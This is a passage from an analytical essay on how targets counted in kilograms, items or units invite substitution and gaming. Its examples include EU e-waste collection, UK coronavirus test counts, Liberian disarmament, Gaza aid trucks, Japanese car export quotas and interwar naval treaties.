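A target in kilograms also gives collectors a reason to prefer heavy things. A 70-kilogram washing machine counts as much as 350 phones weighing 200 grams each, and one van can fetch it from one address. *WEEE highlights from 2024*, from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, lists 35,032 tonnes of large equipment, 11,495 tonnes of small equipment and only 305 tonnes of lamps. A 1 per cent increase in large equipment would add more to the Irish total than all the lamps collected.

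Collectors may have a reason to neglect small items but not act on it. If they do act on it, collection of heavy equipment should have grown faster, relative to sales, than collection of small equipment. The WEEE Forum gives average yearly growth by weight from 2013 to 2022 for sales in the whole EU and for collection in 14 countries that it found to be representative.

| Type of equipment | Growth in sales per year | Growth in collection per year |
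|---|---|---|
| Large equipment, without solar panels | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Fridges and other heating or cooling equipment | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Screens, laptops and tablets | 2.2% | −3.9% |
| Small equipment | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| Small IT and telecoms equipment | −4.9% | 3.5% |
| Lamps | 0.7% | 9.2% |

Collection of large equipment grew 4.8 percentage points a year faster than sales. The gap was 6.2 points for small equipment and more than 8 for small IT equipment and lamps. These figures give no sign that collectors turned away from small items, but they don't rule it out, since collection of small items may have started from a very low level and might have grown even faster under another target. The fall in screens probably has a harmless cause, because flat televisions are much lighter than the tube sets people were throwing out a decade earlier.

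Heavy appliances also escape official collection. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) estimates that official schemes fail to collect 46 per cent of electronic waste. People export some of this waste illegally and mix some with scrap metal, and the rest is untraced. A washing machine is mostly metal, so a scrap dealer has as much reason to want it as an official collector does. Most countries, then, have not met the collection target with heavy appliances or any other electronic waste.

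### What recyclers can leave out

Substitution is easier to see after collection, at the recycling plant. Separate targets set the minimum share of the collected weight that must be recycled or prepared for reuse, for example 80 per cent for large household appliances and 55 per cent for small ones. Countries do well on these targets, with a combined rate for recycling and reuse that has stayed between 80 and 84 per cent, according to the European Commission.

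These targets don't distinguish between materials, and they are based on the weight that goes into recycling rather than the materials that come out. EuRIC (2025), which represents European recyclers, puts the average content of electronic waste at 40 per cent metals, 25 per cent plastics and 0.01 per cent precious metals. A tonne of it contains about 100 grams of precious metals. If a recycler lost those 100 grams and recovered everything else, his recycling rate might not fall at all under the present rules, and it would fall by only 0.01 percentage points if the rules counted what came out.

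The Commission concludes that the targets do not encourage the recovery of secondary raw materials, which manufacturers can use again. Only about 23 per cent of recycling plants apply high-quality treatment standards. Some secondary raw materials are on the EU's list of critical raw materials, which are important to its economy and at risk of shortage. UA.News' *ЄС планує обмежити експорт металобрухту та відходів із критичною сировиною* reports that the European Court of Auditors found that EU recyclers do not recover ten of these critical materials at all, including lithium and gallium.

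The weight targets are probably not the main cause of this loss. The Commission notes that recovery depends largely on the plant's method and the material's value. A recycler has a financial reason to extract gold if there is enough of it, but may lose money on gallium whether or not a target exists. The targets don't correct this problem, and they also hide it, because a country can report a rate above 80 per cent while its recyclers discard the materials the EU most wants to keep.

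Reuse has a similar problem. A repaired washing machine and a shredded one can add the same weight to the combined rate, although the repaired one saves somebody from buying another. Preparation for reuse contributed only about 2 per cent toward the targets. The EEB's *Europe’s growing e-waste crisis demands urgent action, NGOs warn* (2026) therefore asks for separate reuse targets and for collectors to pick out working devices before anyone recycles them. (The EEB, or European Environmental Bureau, is a federation of environmental groups.)

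### Proposed reforms

The Commission must decide by the end of 2026 whether to propose new rules. According to UA.News's summary of a Politico report, Politico expects a proposal for a Circular Economy Act on 15 December. The draft Politico obtained includes minimum EU-wide standards for treating and sorting scrap metal and critical materials. These standards would cover how recyclers work, so a plant could no longer comply just by processing enough weight.

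Another proposal, which the Commission made in July 2025, would make weight matter more by charging member states 2 euros for every kilogram of electronic waste they fail to collect. Mondaq's *EU WEEE Directive Reform* explains that the money would go into the EU budget. At that rate, collecting the 70-kilogram washing machine would save a government 140 euros, and collecting a 200-gram phone would save it 40 cents. The charge might well increase collection of both. But where the two compete for the same vans and staff, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies, and a stronger reward for kilograms gives collectors more reason to neglect phones.

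The WEEE Forum proposes targets for collection services, reuse, critical materials and waste that leaves the official system, as well as for weight. It also examined separate collection targets for each category of equipment, which would prevent countries from making up for uncollected phones with washing machines. But phones share a category with printers and desktop computers, so collectors could still meet that category's weight target more easily by looking for heavier printers.

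## How have counts of items been met with cheap items?

If electronic-waste targets counted devices instead of kilograms, a phone would earn the same credit as a washing machine, and collectors would do better to look for phones. A target that counts items favors whichever item is cheapest to add, so the definition of an item matters a great deal. Under some rules, an unused test kit, a single glove and a bag of cartridges have each counted as one item.

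### Coronavirus tests in Britain

On 2 April 2020, the British government announced a goal of carrying out 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of the month. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, later claimed to have reached it. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported that the government had changed how it counted tests in order to hit the target. The total included home testing kits that the programme had posted but nobody had yet returned, as The Independent's *Coronavirus* noted in May.

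Posting a kit is the easy part of a home test. Somebody still has to take the swab and send it back, and a laboratory has to get a result from it, before anyone knows more about who is infected.

Sir David Norgrove chaired the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics. On 11 May, Norgrove (2020) wrote to Hancock to ask whether the target was meant to reflect testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested.

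The figures for Norgrove's four descriptions can differ a good deal. Suppose laboratories can process 100 tests a day. Nurses swab 40 people, and the programme posts 50 kits, of which 20 come back. The laboratories get no result from 4 of the swabs, and 5 people have taken two tests each. Capacity is then 100, but 60 tests have been administered, 56 results have been received and 55 people have been tested. Adding the nurses' 40 tests to the 50 posted kits gives 90, which matches none of the four.

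Norgrove wrote again on 2 June. He said the government seemed to want the highest total it could publish, "even at the expense of understanding", as quoted in City A.M.'s *UK statistics watchdog hits out at government use of coronavirus testing data*. He also pointed out that there were no data on how many people had successfully completed the kits they received, as Gulf Times' *Ministers misleading public on virus tests* reports. So outsiders could see that the total overstated the number of completed tests, but not by how much.

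By then the government had a second goal, 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. Hancock announced that the country had met this goal too, but he was counting daily capacity. According to City A.M., the programme carried out just over 115,000 tests that day. Capacity is even easier to supply than posted kits, because a laboratory's full capacity counts even when its machines are idle.

Whether the April figure was substitution or false reporting depends on its label. The number of kits posted was presumably right, and a total headed "tests done and kits posted" would have been true. But the announced goal was to carry out tests, and an unopened kit is not a completed test. The government could count it as one because it set the target, chose the counting rule and announced the result. The director of the bolt factory could not have done the same, because the ministry decided what counted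 as a bolt.

Hancock (2020) replied on 11 June that officials had set up the programme very quickly to meet an urgent need, while also trying to produce a range of statistics. Posting kits made sense because people with symptoms could test themselves without leaving home, but that doesn't justify counting a kit before anyone has used it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *COVID-19 testing data* gives two purposes for the statistics, which are to show where infections occur and to help run the testing programme. A manager might want to know how many kits had gone out, but would want that number kept separate from the results.

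### Protective equipment

When British ministers faced complaints about personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks and gowns, they also often pointed out that the government had delivered a billion items. According to the NZ Herald, an investigation by the BBC programme *Panorama* found that more than half of these were surgical gloves, often counted singly instead of in pairs. The total also included waste bags, detergent and paper towels, which people don't usually call PPE.

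When the total later reached two billion, the UK government published its own breakdown in a press release, which listed 1.1 billion gloves, 341 million masks, 313 million aprons and 4 million gowns. Gloves made up about 55 per cent of the items and gowns 0.2 per cent. Counting the gloves in pairs would have reduced the total to about 1.45 billion for the same supplies.

The notes to a later UK government release, *Personal protective equipment distributed for use by health and social care services* (2021), explain the counting rules. Each glove counted as one item, so a box of 200 added as much to the total as 200 gowns. A 100-millilitre bottle of hand sanitiser counted the same as a litre bottle. Paper towels, however, were counted by the sleeve, so 250 sheets added only one item.

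The notes also give a reason for counting gloves singly: a clinical procedure may use one, two or four. A count of pairs would not have matched the number of procedures either. No single total can show whether a hospital has enough equipment, because a nurse who needs a gown can't use gloves instead. Separate figures for each type of item, which the government did publish, are more useful.

This is weaker evidence of substitution than the testing case. The billion seems to have been a total that ministers quoted rather than a target anyone had to reach, and hospitals do use far more gloves than gowns. The breakdown doesn't show that anybody bought gloves to raise the total or went without gowns as a result, but it does show that a true total can sound reassuring while giving almost no information about the item in short supply.

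### Guns and ammunition in Liberia

Liberia's second civil war ended with a peace agreement in August 2003. A United Nations mission then ran a programme to disarm the fighters and return them to civilian life. Its planners expected about 38,000 people. Each participant would receive $300 in two instalments and some food, and later schooling or job training.

Nichols (2005) describes the programme in *Armed and Aimless*. He was one of its officers from mid-2004, and interviewed peacekeepers, officials and former fighters. To join, a man had to hand over an item from a list of approved weapons and ammunition. The list set how many people could join with each item.

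| Handed over | People admitted |
|---|---|
| Working rifle or pistol | 1 |
| Belt-fed machine gun | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft gun | 4 |
| Heavy mortar or howitzer | 6 |
| 1 mortar bomb | 1 |
| 2 hand grenades | 1 |
| 150 rounds of ammunition | 1 |

A fighter with a rifle and 150 cartridges could therefore hand in the cartridges, keep the rifle and get the same benefits. He might also have kept the rifle because neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire had announced a disarmament programme that was to pay $900. Only Ivorian fighters would qualify, but a Liberian could offer his gun to one of them for a share of the money.

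By the end, 102,193 people had gone through disarmament, and the mission had collected 27,804 weapons and about 7.1 million rounds of small-arms ammunition. Amnesty International's *Liberia* (2008) gives slightly higher totals of 103,019 people and 28,314 weapons. On either count, there were more than 3.6 people for every weapon.

Part of this gap was intended. Women and children who had been with the armed groups, for example as cooks or porters, didn't have to bring a weapon, and Nichols reports that 19,350 of them entered without weapons or ammunition. That leaves about 83,000 people who should have handed something over. If each weapon admitted one person, some 55,000 of them must have entered by handing in only ammunition. The mission collected enough cartridges to admit 47,500 people, and enough rockets, mortar bombs and hand grenades to admit another 26,000 or so. These sums are rough,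 because some people handed in more than they needed to and others shared a weapon, but ammunition could easily account for the 55,000.

A weapon or lot of ammunition that qualified for the $300 payment had a market value of $30 to $50, according to Nichols. Some commanders took weapons from their own fighters and gave them to people from whom they could easily collect the payments. Others sold weapons and ammunition to civilians who wanted to join. People reportedly smuggled ammunition in from Guinea, and in Sierra Leone soldiers were caught trying to steal grenades to sell to Liberians.

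Nobody knows how many of the entrants had no connection with the armed groups. One UN official told Nichols that no more than 60,000 were legitimate, which would leave about 42,000 who were not. Amnesty International, which drew on Nichols's work, reports an official's figure of up to 40,000. Both figures may well come from the same person, so they should not be treated as independent estimates.

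Later arrivals seem to have brought fewer weapons each, which fits the idea that people learned to bring the minimum. UN News' *UN mission disarms over 18,000 ex-rebels in Liberia* (2004) reports that by 28 April 2004, more than 18,415 people had surrendered 10,653 weapons, or one for every 1.7 people, and over 3 million rounds of ammunition. If both sets of figures are right, the remaining 84,000 or so people brought about 17,000 weapons, or one for every five people. But more of the unarmed women and children may have come later, and the best-armed fighters may have come first.

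The mission's running totals were also unreliable. On the forms that recorded each surrender, the code for an AK-47 rifle was 7 and the code for a 120-millimetre mortar was 1. The two digits looked alike in handwriting, so clerks recorded far too many mortars. Officials discovered the error when they counted the weapons before destroying them. Recounting the cartridges, however, would not have shown whether the person who brought them had ever been a fighter, so the mission relied on interviews to establish that. Military observers asked applicants about their part in the war and sometimes had them take a gun apart, but there were no standard questions, and the observers often had to rely on information from the commanders.

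The share of Liberia's weapons that the programme removed can be roughly estimated from serial numbers. The mission compared those of the weapons it had collected with records of arms shipped from Yugoslavia in 2002. By early October 2004 it had recovered 3,175 of the 5,000 rifles in those shipments, 184 of the 200 missile launchers and 459 of the 791 rockets, or 64 per cent overall. If the same share held for all weapons, about 14,000 were still missing. Nichols calls this calculation exceptionally crude, partly because commanders may have known that the UN was tracking these shipments and handed those weapons in first. Even so, it suggests that the programme collected well over half of the guns, a better result than the ratio of people to weapons implies.

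The programme did less well at helping the people it was for. Its training budget covered far fewer participants, and in December 2004 the UN Development Programme calculated that 47,000 people would miss out unless donors provided another $44 million. Some people who should have qualified never got in. None of the women Amnesty International interviewed had known they could join without a weapon. One girl who had washed, cooked and carried rice for government troops stayed away because she had no ammunition.

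Some UN officials thought the programme should have refused small-arms ammunition or asked for more than 150 rounds. A stricter rule would have kept out some civilians, but also some real fighters, because several men had sometimes shared one gun and others said their commanders had taken theirs. Requiring more rounds would also have done little to stop a commander with a large stock of ammunition.

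### Cars that could burn ethanol

Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in the United States aim to save fuel by requiring each carmaker's new vehicles to average a minimum number of miles per gallon. For years the standards gave carmakers a bonus for building flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on ordinary petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85 per cent ethanol. Carmakers earned the bonus whatever fuel the owner put in the tank. In an early version of their study, the economists Anderson and Sallee describe these vehicles as "credited with far better mileage than they actually achieve".

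Most owners had little chance to buy E85. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming*, carmakers sold over 800,000 vehicles that could run on E85 in 2002, almost 400,000 of them sport utility vehicles, but only 182 places nationwide sold the fuel in January 2004. The campaign group opposed a government decision to extend the bonus for four more years, and one of its staff claimed that most of these vehicles "never use a drop of alternative fuel". That is an advocate's estimate, but with so few pumps, it seems unlikely that most of the cars ran on ethanol. The rule limited the damage by capping the bonus at 0.9 miles per gallon on a carmaker's average.

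Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the loophole to estimate what it costs carmakers to improve fuel economy. Regulators want to know this, but outsiders can't easily observe a carmaker's engineering costs, and the carmaker has a reason to exaggerate them. The cost of making a car able to burn ethanol is easier to find out. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, cites the two economists for a figure of $100 to $200 per vehicle.

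An outsider who knows the cost of ethanol equipment can infer roughly what a carmaker spent on its last genuine improvement in fuel economy, even without seeing the engineering accounts. Suppose a company sells a million cars and their average is 0.8 miles per gallon too low. It can close the gap by making 80,000 of the cars able to burn ethanol, at $150 each, which comes to $12 million, or $12 for every car it sells. It could also improve its engines. If an engine improvement would close the same gap for $10 a car, the company will choose that first, but if the improvement would cost $40 a car, it will use ethanol instead. It therefore keeps making genuine improvements until the next one would cost about $12 a car, so the last one it made cost about that much.

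The company equates the marginal costs of its two ways of complying, so that achieving a little more would cost the same either way. From this, Anderson and Sallee estimate that making the standard one mile per gallon stricter would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle.

This works only if the carmaker is trying to comply at the lowest cost and the standard constrains it. Buyers must not care much whether a car can burn ethanol, or the carmaker would have another reason to build it. The carmaker must also be free to claim more of the bonus. Once it has reached the 0.9-mile limit, it can't choose ethanol over a $40 engine improvement, so the cost of the ethanol equipment is only a lower bound on the cost of a genuine improvement. The estimate therefore applies only to a tightening of the standard small enough not to use up the bonus.

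Some companies appear to have been below the limit. Jacobsen, another economist who studied the standards, says Anderson and Sallee found that firms did not take full advantage of the loophole despite its very low cost. Anderson and Sallee's reasoning implies that the next genuine improvement was about as cheap. But the companies might instead have overlooked an easy saving, which would make the estimate less reliable because it assumes they didn't.

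The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later took a different approach in its own rules on carbon dioxide from cars. For plug-in hybrids and cars that can run on natural gas, it planned to assume that drivers would mostly use the cheaper fuel instead of petrol, since saving on fuel was a main reason to buy one. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA fuel economy announcement notes problems with E85* (2012) reports that the agency declined to assume any set share of ethanol use for flexible-fuel cars, which cost about the same as ordinary ones. Somebody who pays thousands more for a plug-in hybrid probably means to plug it in, while buyers who paid nothing extra for a flexible-fuel car may not even know that it can burn ethanol.

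### Aid trucks into Gaza

The ceasefire between Israel and Hamas that took effect in Gaza on 10 October 2025 called for at least 600 trucks of supplies a day, and the two sides soon disagreed about whether Israel was allowing enough in. The agreement's wording is part of the difficulty, because it was unclear whether the 600 referred only to trucks carrying humanitarian aid, according to Associated Press' *What to know about aid entering Gaza* (December 2025).

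Israel said it had met the requirement since the ceasefire began. The United States, which coordinated deliveries from a hub in southern Israel, said Israel had met it for the previous five weeks. COGAT, the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza, said about 80 per cent of the trucks belonged to private businesses, which bring in goods to sell. At that share, about 480 of 600 trucks would be commercial and 120 would carry aid.

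Critics objected that the commercial cargo counted toward the target without meeting people's needs. Refugees International, an aid group, said that commercial supplies often got priority over aid but "do not address humanitarian needs". Some trucks carried cigarettes, mobile phones and snacks. An official of the International Rescue Committee said that much of the food, such as sweets and sugary drinks, had little nutritional value.

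COGAT replied that about 70 per cent of the trucks carried food, and the rest carried medical equipment, tents, clothing and other essential aid. It would not release the underlying data, saying that doing so would benefit Hamas, and its public dashboard had stopped updating after the ceasefire began. So outsiders couldn't check how many of the food trucks carried flour and how many carried sweets.

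Commercial food can feed people too. The Associated Press found that Gaza's markets were better stocked and that high prices for essentials such as flour and meat had begun to ease, although most people still couldn't afford the goods after two years of war. A truck of flour for sale relieves more hunger than a truck of cigarettes, but it helps a family with no money less than free flour would. Most of the traffic didn't qualify if the ceasefire's target of 600 trucks was meant to cover only aid, but all of it did if the target was meant to cover any permitted goods. As with the contractors in Texarkana, the parties can disagree about whether a target has been met because they disagree about what it was for. None of this shows why the trucks carried the mix of cargo they did, which traders, aid groups, donors and Israeli officials all influenced.

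The parties also disputed the number of trucks. Associated Press collected the rival counts.

| Source of the count | Period in 2025 | What it covers | Trucks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | From 10 October | Aid and commercial | At least 600 |
| Report on food security, citing Israeli data | October, after the ceasefire | Aid and commercial | 540 |
| The same report | November | Aid and commercial | 581 |
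| World Food Programme, citing Gaza's chamber of commerce and a Hamas-affiliated ministry | First half of December | Aid and commercial | 256 |
| UN dashboard | 10 October to 21 December | Aid from the UN and its partners that reached its destination | About 130 |

The report in the second and third rows came from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the leading international system for judging how severe a food crisis is. Israel called the report "distorted" and "biased". Its figures were 3 to 10 per cent below the requirement, but the World Food Programme's figure was less than half of the requirement, and Associated Press could not establish why they differed.

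The UN's 130 trucks a day are close to the 120 aid trucks implied by Israel's figures. They are harder to reconcile with the count of 256, because a fifth of 256 is only about 50. Either the commercial share was much lower than COGAT said, UN deliveries fell sharply in December, or the sources counted trucks differently, but these figures aren't enough to tell which.

Prewar traffic is also a doubtful baseline. UN agencies have often compared wartime deliveries with the number of trucks that entered Gaza before the war, but critics object that the earlier trucks also carried building materials and other commercial goods. If much of the drop was in cement, the comparison could exaggerate the fall in food deliveries. It could also understate the need for food deliveries, because Gaza's own farms and bakeries supplied some of the food before the war, and the fighting destroyed many of them.

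### From tonnes to calories

One way to improve on a count of trucks is to work out what they carried. *Food supplied to Gaza during seven months of the Hamas-Israel war* (Fliss-Isakov, Troen, Endevelt and several co-authors, 2025) does this for an earlier period, January to July 2024. COGAT gave the researchers its register of food shipments by land and air, which included commercial shipments and listed the contents of each.

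Where the donor had not supplied the weight of the food, they used an average for that kind of truck, such as 30 tonnes for wheat flour and 15 tonnes for other food from UN agencies. In most cases they then subtracted 15 per cent for losses. For standard food parcels they subtracted 40 per cent, because a 12-kilogram Red Cross parcel holds only about 7 kilograms of dry food. If a shipment mixed food with clothing or medical supplies, they first assumed that half of its weight was food.

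They used food tables to find the energy, protein, fat and iron in each kind of food. They then divided the totals by Gaza's population of about 2.2 million and by the number of days.

By their figures, two trucks that count equally can carry very different amounts of food. A truck with 15 tonnes of parcels from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, holds about 9 tonnes of food after the 40 per cent reduction, or about 35 million kilocalories at 394.5 kilocalories per 100 grams. A 15-tonne truck with Red Cross parcels and other supplies holds about 4.5 tonnes of food, or 16 million kilocalories.

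After losses, the food totalled 478,229 tonnes, or about a kilogram per person per day. Each person's daily share contained 3,004 kilocalories, 98 grams of protein, 61 grams of fat and 23 milligrams of iron. Fliss-Isakov and colleagues compared this with the Sphere standards, which humanitarian organisations use as minimum requirements. They judged that the food exceeded the minimum except in February, when deliveries dropped. Energy, protein and fat were above the standard, but iron fell short.

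The iron result matters because the researchers used iron as a rough sign of how much meat, fish, eggs and similar food was arriving. Flour supplies calories cheaply, so a population can receive enough energy and still lack other nutrients. A calorie target would be better than a truck target, but suppliers could meet it with flour and oil. The study examined only four quantities and did not assess other nutrients, such as vitamins.

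The researchers tested their assumptions by doubling the main allowance for losses from 15 to 30 per cent, which would reduce 3,004 kilocalories to about 2,470 if it applied to all of the food. They also adjusted the requirements for Gaza's high share of children. Their conclusion about energy, protein and fat held up. But all of this depends on the register kept by COGAT, which belongs to one side in the war, and the lead author gives an address at Israel's health ministry. Neither fact makes the figures wrong, but an independent record of the same shipments would make them more convincing.

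Even a perfect register would show only what crossed the border. Food can then spoil, armed groups can steal it, fighting can cut the roads needed to deliver it, and people may not be able to afford it. An average also hides unequal distribution. If half of the population had 5,000 kilocalories a day available and the other half 1,000, the average would be 3,000, close to the study's result, while a million people starved. This was a serious possibility in early 2024, when the IPC projected famine in northern Gaza. Fliss-Isakov and colleagues call supply "a necessary initial condition" for meeting people's needs, and acknowledge that they had no reliable data on what people in Gaza could get or ate.

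The study also ended more than a year before the ceasefire, so it can't settle the argument about the 600 trucks. For the period after the ceasefire, the UN's dashboard comes somewhat closer to measuring consumption, because it records whether aid reached its destination as well as whether it crossed the border. Between 10 October and 21 December 2025, 9,379 trucks arrived, and crowds or armed gangs intercepted 156 others. More than 80 per cent of the aid by weight was food.

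People's diets were improving by then. The IPC found "notable improvements" since the ceasefire and said famine had not spread beyond Gaza City, but it still considered the whole territory at risk. According to the Associated Press, the amount of aid in each truck varied sharply because of Israeli restrictions. That December, some households received rations that covered only 75 per cent of their minimum calorie needs. The World Food Programme said it was trying to reach as many people as possible. Families with money left could buy more food in the markets.

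## What happens when the counted quantity is a limit?

A limit on the number of units gives anyone who wants what the units do a reason to put more of that function into each one, as the bolt importer did when he filled his allowance with heavy bolts. A charge on each unit has a similar effect.

### Why a charge per unit favours the better good

Suppose a crate of ordinary apples costs 10 where the apples grow and a crate of better ones costs 20. Shipping adds 10 to either crate, so buyers in a distant city pay 20 and 30. The better apples cost twice as much as the ordinary ones at the orchard but only 1.5 times as much in the city, so they should make up a larger share of what the city buys. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, after Armen Alchian and William Allen, who described it in 1964. The city may still buy fewer good apples in total, because shipping makes both kinds more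 expensive.

A percentage charge doesn't have this effect. At 50 per cent, the two crates would cost 15 and 30, so the better one would still cost twice as much.

Barzel applied similar reasoning to taxes in 1976. According to *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution*, he argued that a per-unit tax falls on only one attribute of a good, its quantity, so people move toward untaxed attributes, such as taste or durability. His argument goes further than the apples because producers can also redesign the good. For example, if a government taxed every light bulb by the same amount, a bulb that lasts twice as long would save its buyer one tax payment.

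Barzel looked for this pattern in the petrol market and did not find it. *Excise Taxation and Product Quality* repeated the test with better data and found that premium and mid-grade petrol gained market share when per-unit taxes rose, but not when percentage taxes rose. The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of fixed-rate taxes, lists similar findings for wine, cigarettes and beer.

A limit works like a charge because an exporter who uses a place under it for one car can't use that place for another, and loses whatever the other car would have earned. Suppose a basic car costs $5,000 to build and a better one costs $6,000, and that the better one gives its owner 18 per cent more of what economists call "services", such as comfort and speed.

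| | Basic car | Better car |
|---|---|---|
| Units of service | 100 | 118 |
| Cost per unit of service, no restriction | $50.00 | $50.85 |
| The same, if a place in the quota is worth $1,000 | $60.00 | $59.32 |
| The same, under a 20 per cent tariff | $60.00 | $61.02 |

The basic car is the cheaper way to supply services when there is no restriction or when there is a tariff. A quota makes the better car cheaper per unit of service, so the exporter should switch to it.

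### Japanese cars in America

By early 1981 American carmakers had laid off many workers, and senators had introduced a bill to cap car imports from Japan. On 1 May the Japanese government announced that it would limit exports itself. It set the limit by number of vehicles, regardless of price, and allowed 1.68 million cars in the year to March 1982, plus some utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico, for a total of 1,832,500. A ministry divided the allowance among the carmakers.

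The exporters met the limit almost exactly, with about 1,833,300 vehicles. That was 9 per cent fewer than in the previous year, but the total value of the imports rose 7 per cent because the average price rose 17 per cent.

This price increase might have reflected both better cars and higher prices for the same cars. To separate the two, Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, used a hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. He compared 22 Japanese models by weight, length, horsepower, fuel consumption and equipment such as air conditioning. He then applied the same estimated values to the cars sold in both years, so his measure of quality could rise only if the cars or the mix of models had changed.

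Between 1980 and 1981, the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8 per cent and their quality by 6.0 per cent. Feenstra used small American cars, which rose by 11.4 per cent in price and 0.7 per cent in quality, to estimate what would have happened without the quota. By this comparison, the price of the Japanese cars rose by an extra 8.4 percentage points, of which 5.3, or about two-thirds, came from higher quality. The comparison would be less reliable if the quota had also let American makers raise their prices. Feenstra thought this unlikely, since small cars, the closest rivals of the imports, had risen in price less than larger ones.

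The expensive models changed most. The Datsun 810 Maxima became heavier and came with air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard, and the Toyota Cressida gained weight and horsepower. Total imports fell, but imports of these two models rose by the largest percentages, apart from a model that had just gone on sale.

One year of improvement could have been a coincidence. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) therefore compared Japanese cars with small Japanese trucks between 1979 and 1985. The cars were under a quota, while the United States had restricted the trucks with a 25 per cent tariff since August 1980. If the theory is right, the quota should have improved the cars, but the tariff should not have improved the trucks. The cars improved substantially, while the evidence on the trucks was ambiguous.

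Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, gives slightly revised figures. Car prices rose by 49 per cent between 1980 and 1985 and quality by 25 per cent, so quality accounted for about half of the increase. The earlier two-thirds was a share of the price rise after subtracting inflation, not of the whole rise. He also estimated how much the quota raised the price of each car.

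| Year | Rise in quality | Extra price per car due to the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.3% | no quota |
| 1981 | 7.4% | $434 |
| 1982 | 5.0% | $707 |
| 1983 | 4.1% | $1,085 |
| 1984 | 3.4% | $1,096 |
| 1985 | 3.7% | $256 |

The jump in 1981 fits the theory well, but the last row doesn't. The estimate for 1985 is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero, yet quality went on rising. Carmakers plan new models years ahead, so they may have been slow to respond to a weaker quota, or they may have been improving their cars for other reasons too. The comparison also relies on only one year of growth before the quota. The quota probably caused much of the upgrading, but attributing the whole 25 per cent to it would go too far.

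Buyers valued some of the improvements at less than they cost. Feenstra estimates that the upgrading wasted about $500 per car in 1985, compared with a tariff that raised prices equally. By then, the average car had gained about $1,600 in quality since 1980. Some buyers who would have preferred a cheap, plain car presumably paid for air conditioning because plain cars had become scarce.

The same thing seems to have happened with steel. Boorstein and Feenstra found in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74* that the quality of imported steel rose by 7.4 per cent while an earlier restraint was in force.

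Carmakers could also avoid the count by building Japanese cars in the United States, because those cars were not exports. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007), imported and American-built Japanese cars together passed 25 per cent of American sales by 1990. A sharp rise in the yen after 1985 gave carmakers another reason to build in the United States, because it made imports more expensive.

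### Warships by the ton

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their navies by *standard displacement*. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Standard displacement was the weight of a complete ship ready for sea, including its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water, but not fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, kept this definition for surface ships, but for submarines it also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

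A designer could therefore add fuel to extend a ship's range, and only the weight of the tanks would count against the allowance. Japan's Chidori-class torpedo boats, for example, had a standard displacement of 535 tons but weighed 738 tons fully loaded, so more than a quarter of their full weight didn't count.

Guns and engines did count, so a designer who wanted more of them had to save weight elsewhere, such as by using a lighter hull or thinner armour. Weight also counted the same wherever it was in the ship. A ton of guns on deck used up as much of the allowance as a ton of iron in the bottom of the hull, although the iron makes a ship more stable and the guns make it less stable. This gave designers a reason to accept less stability.

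The 1922 treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, its largest and most heavily armed warships. It set no total for cruisers but put a ceiling on each one, as export rules for AI chips also do for single items. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes the competition that followed in "treaty cruisers", built to both limits, and in submarines, many designed for long range. France and Japan in particular built both to make up for having fewer capital ships.

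The 1930 treaty extended the totals to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. It also exempted ships between 600 and 2,000 tons if they carried no torpedo tubes, had at most four guns larger than 3 inches, were not designed to exceed 20 knots and met certain other conditions. The smaller ships did not have to meet any of these conditions, so a 535-ton ship could carry four torpedo tubes without counting toward its navy's total, while a 700-ton ship with one tube counted.

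Japan planned 20 boats of the Chidori class. As built, each had three 127-millimetre guns and four torpedo tubes and could reach 30 knots. Japan's Momi-class destroyers, from around 1921, had three slightly smaller guns and the same number of tubes, but each weighed 1,020 tons fully loaded. The Chidori boats were slower but 28 per cent lighter.

One of them, the *Tomozuru*, entered service on 24 February 1934 and capsized in a storm 16 days later. The navy then had to review the stability of its other recent ships and those still under construction. It rebuilt the *Tomozuru* with smaller guns and two torpedo tubes instead of four. The rebuilt boat had a standard displacement of 600 tons, the most the exemption allowed, and was 2 knots slower.

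The Chidori design exploited the treaty without breaking it. Declaring a cruiser at 10,000 tons and building it at 11,000 is false reporting, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers of the period did exceed the limit. Either method produces a ship that looks surprisingly powerful for its declared tonnage, so a rival navy could not tell from the number of guns which method had been used. It would have had to measure the ship, for example by checking how deep it sat in the water.

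### Cars that gained weight to qualify

Japan's fuel-economy rules set a minimum distance per litre of fuel, but the minimum falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so carmakers have a reason to push a car over a weight threshold. In an invented example, a car below 1,000 kilograms must travel at least 20 kilometres on a litre, and a car of 1,000 kilograms or more must travel only 18. A 980-kilogram car that travels 19 kilometres fails. If its maker adds 20 kilograms, it passes, although it now burns slightly more fuel.

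Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used bunching analysis to look for such cars. Without the steps, the number of cars should vary fairly smoothly with weight. If carmakers add weight to reach a step, there should be more cars than this pattern predicts at or just above the step, and fewer below it.

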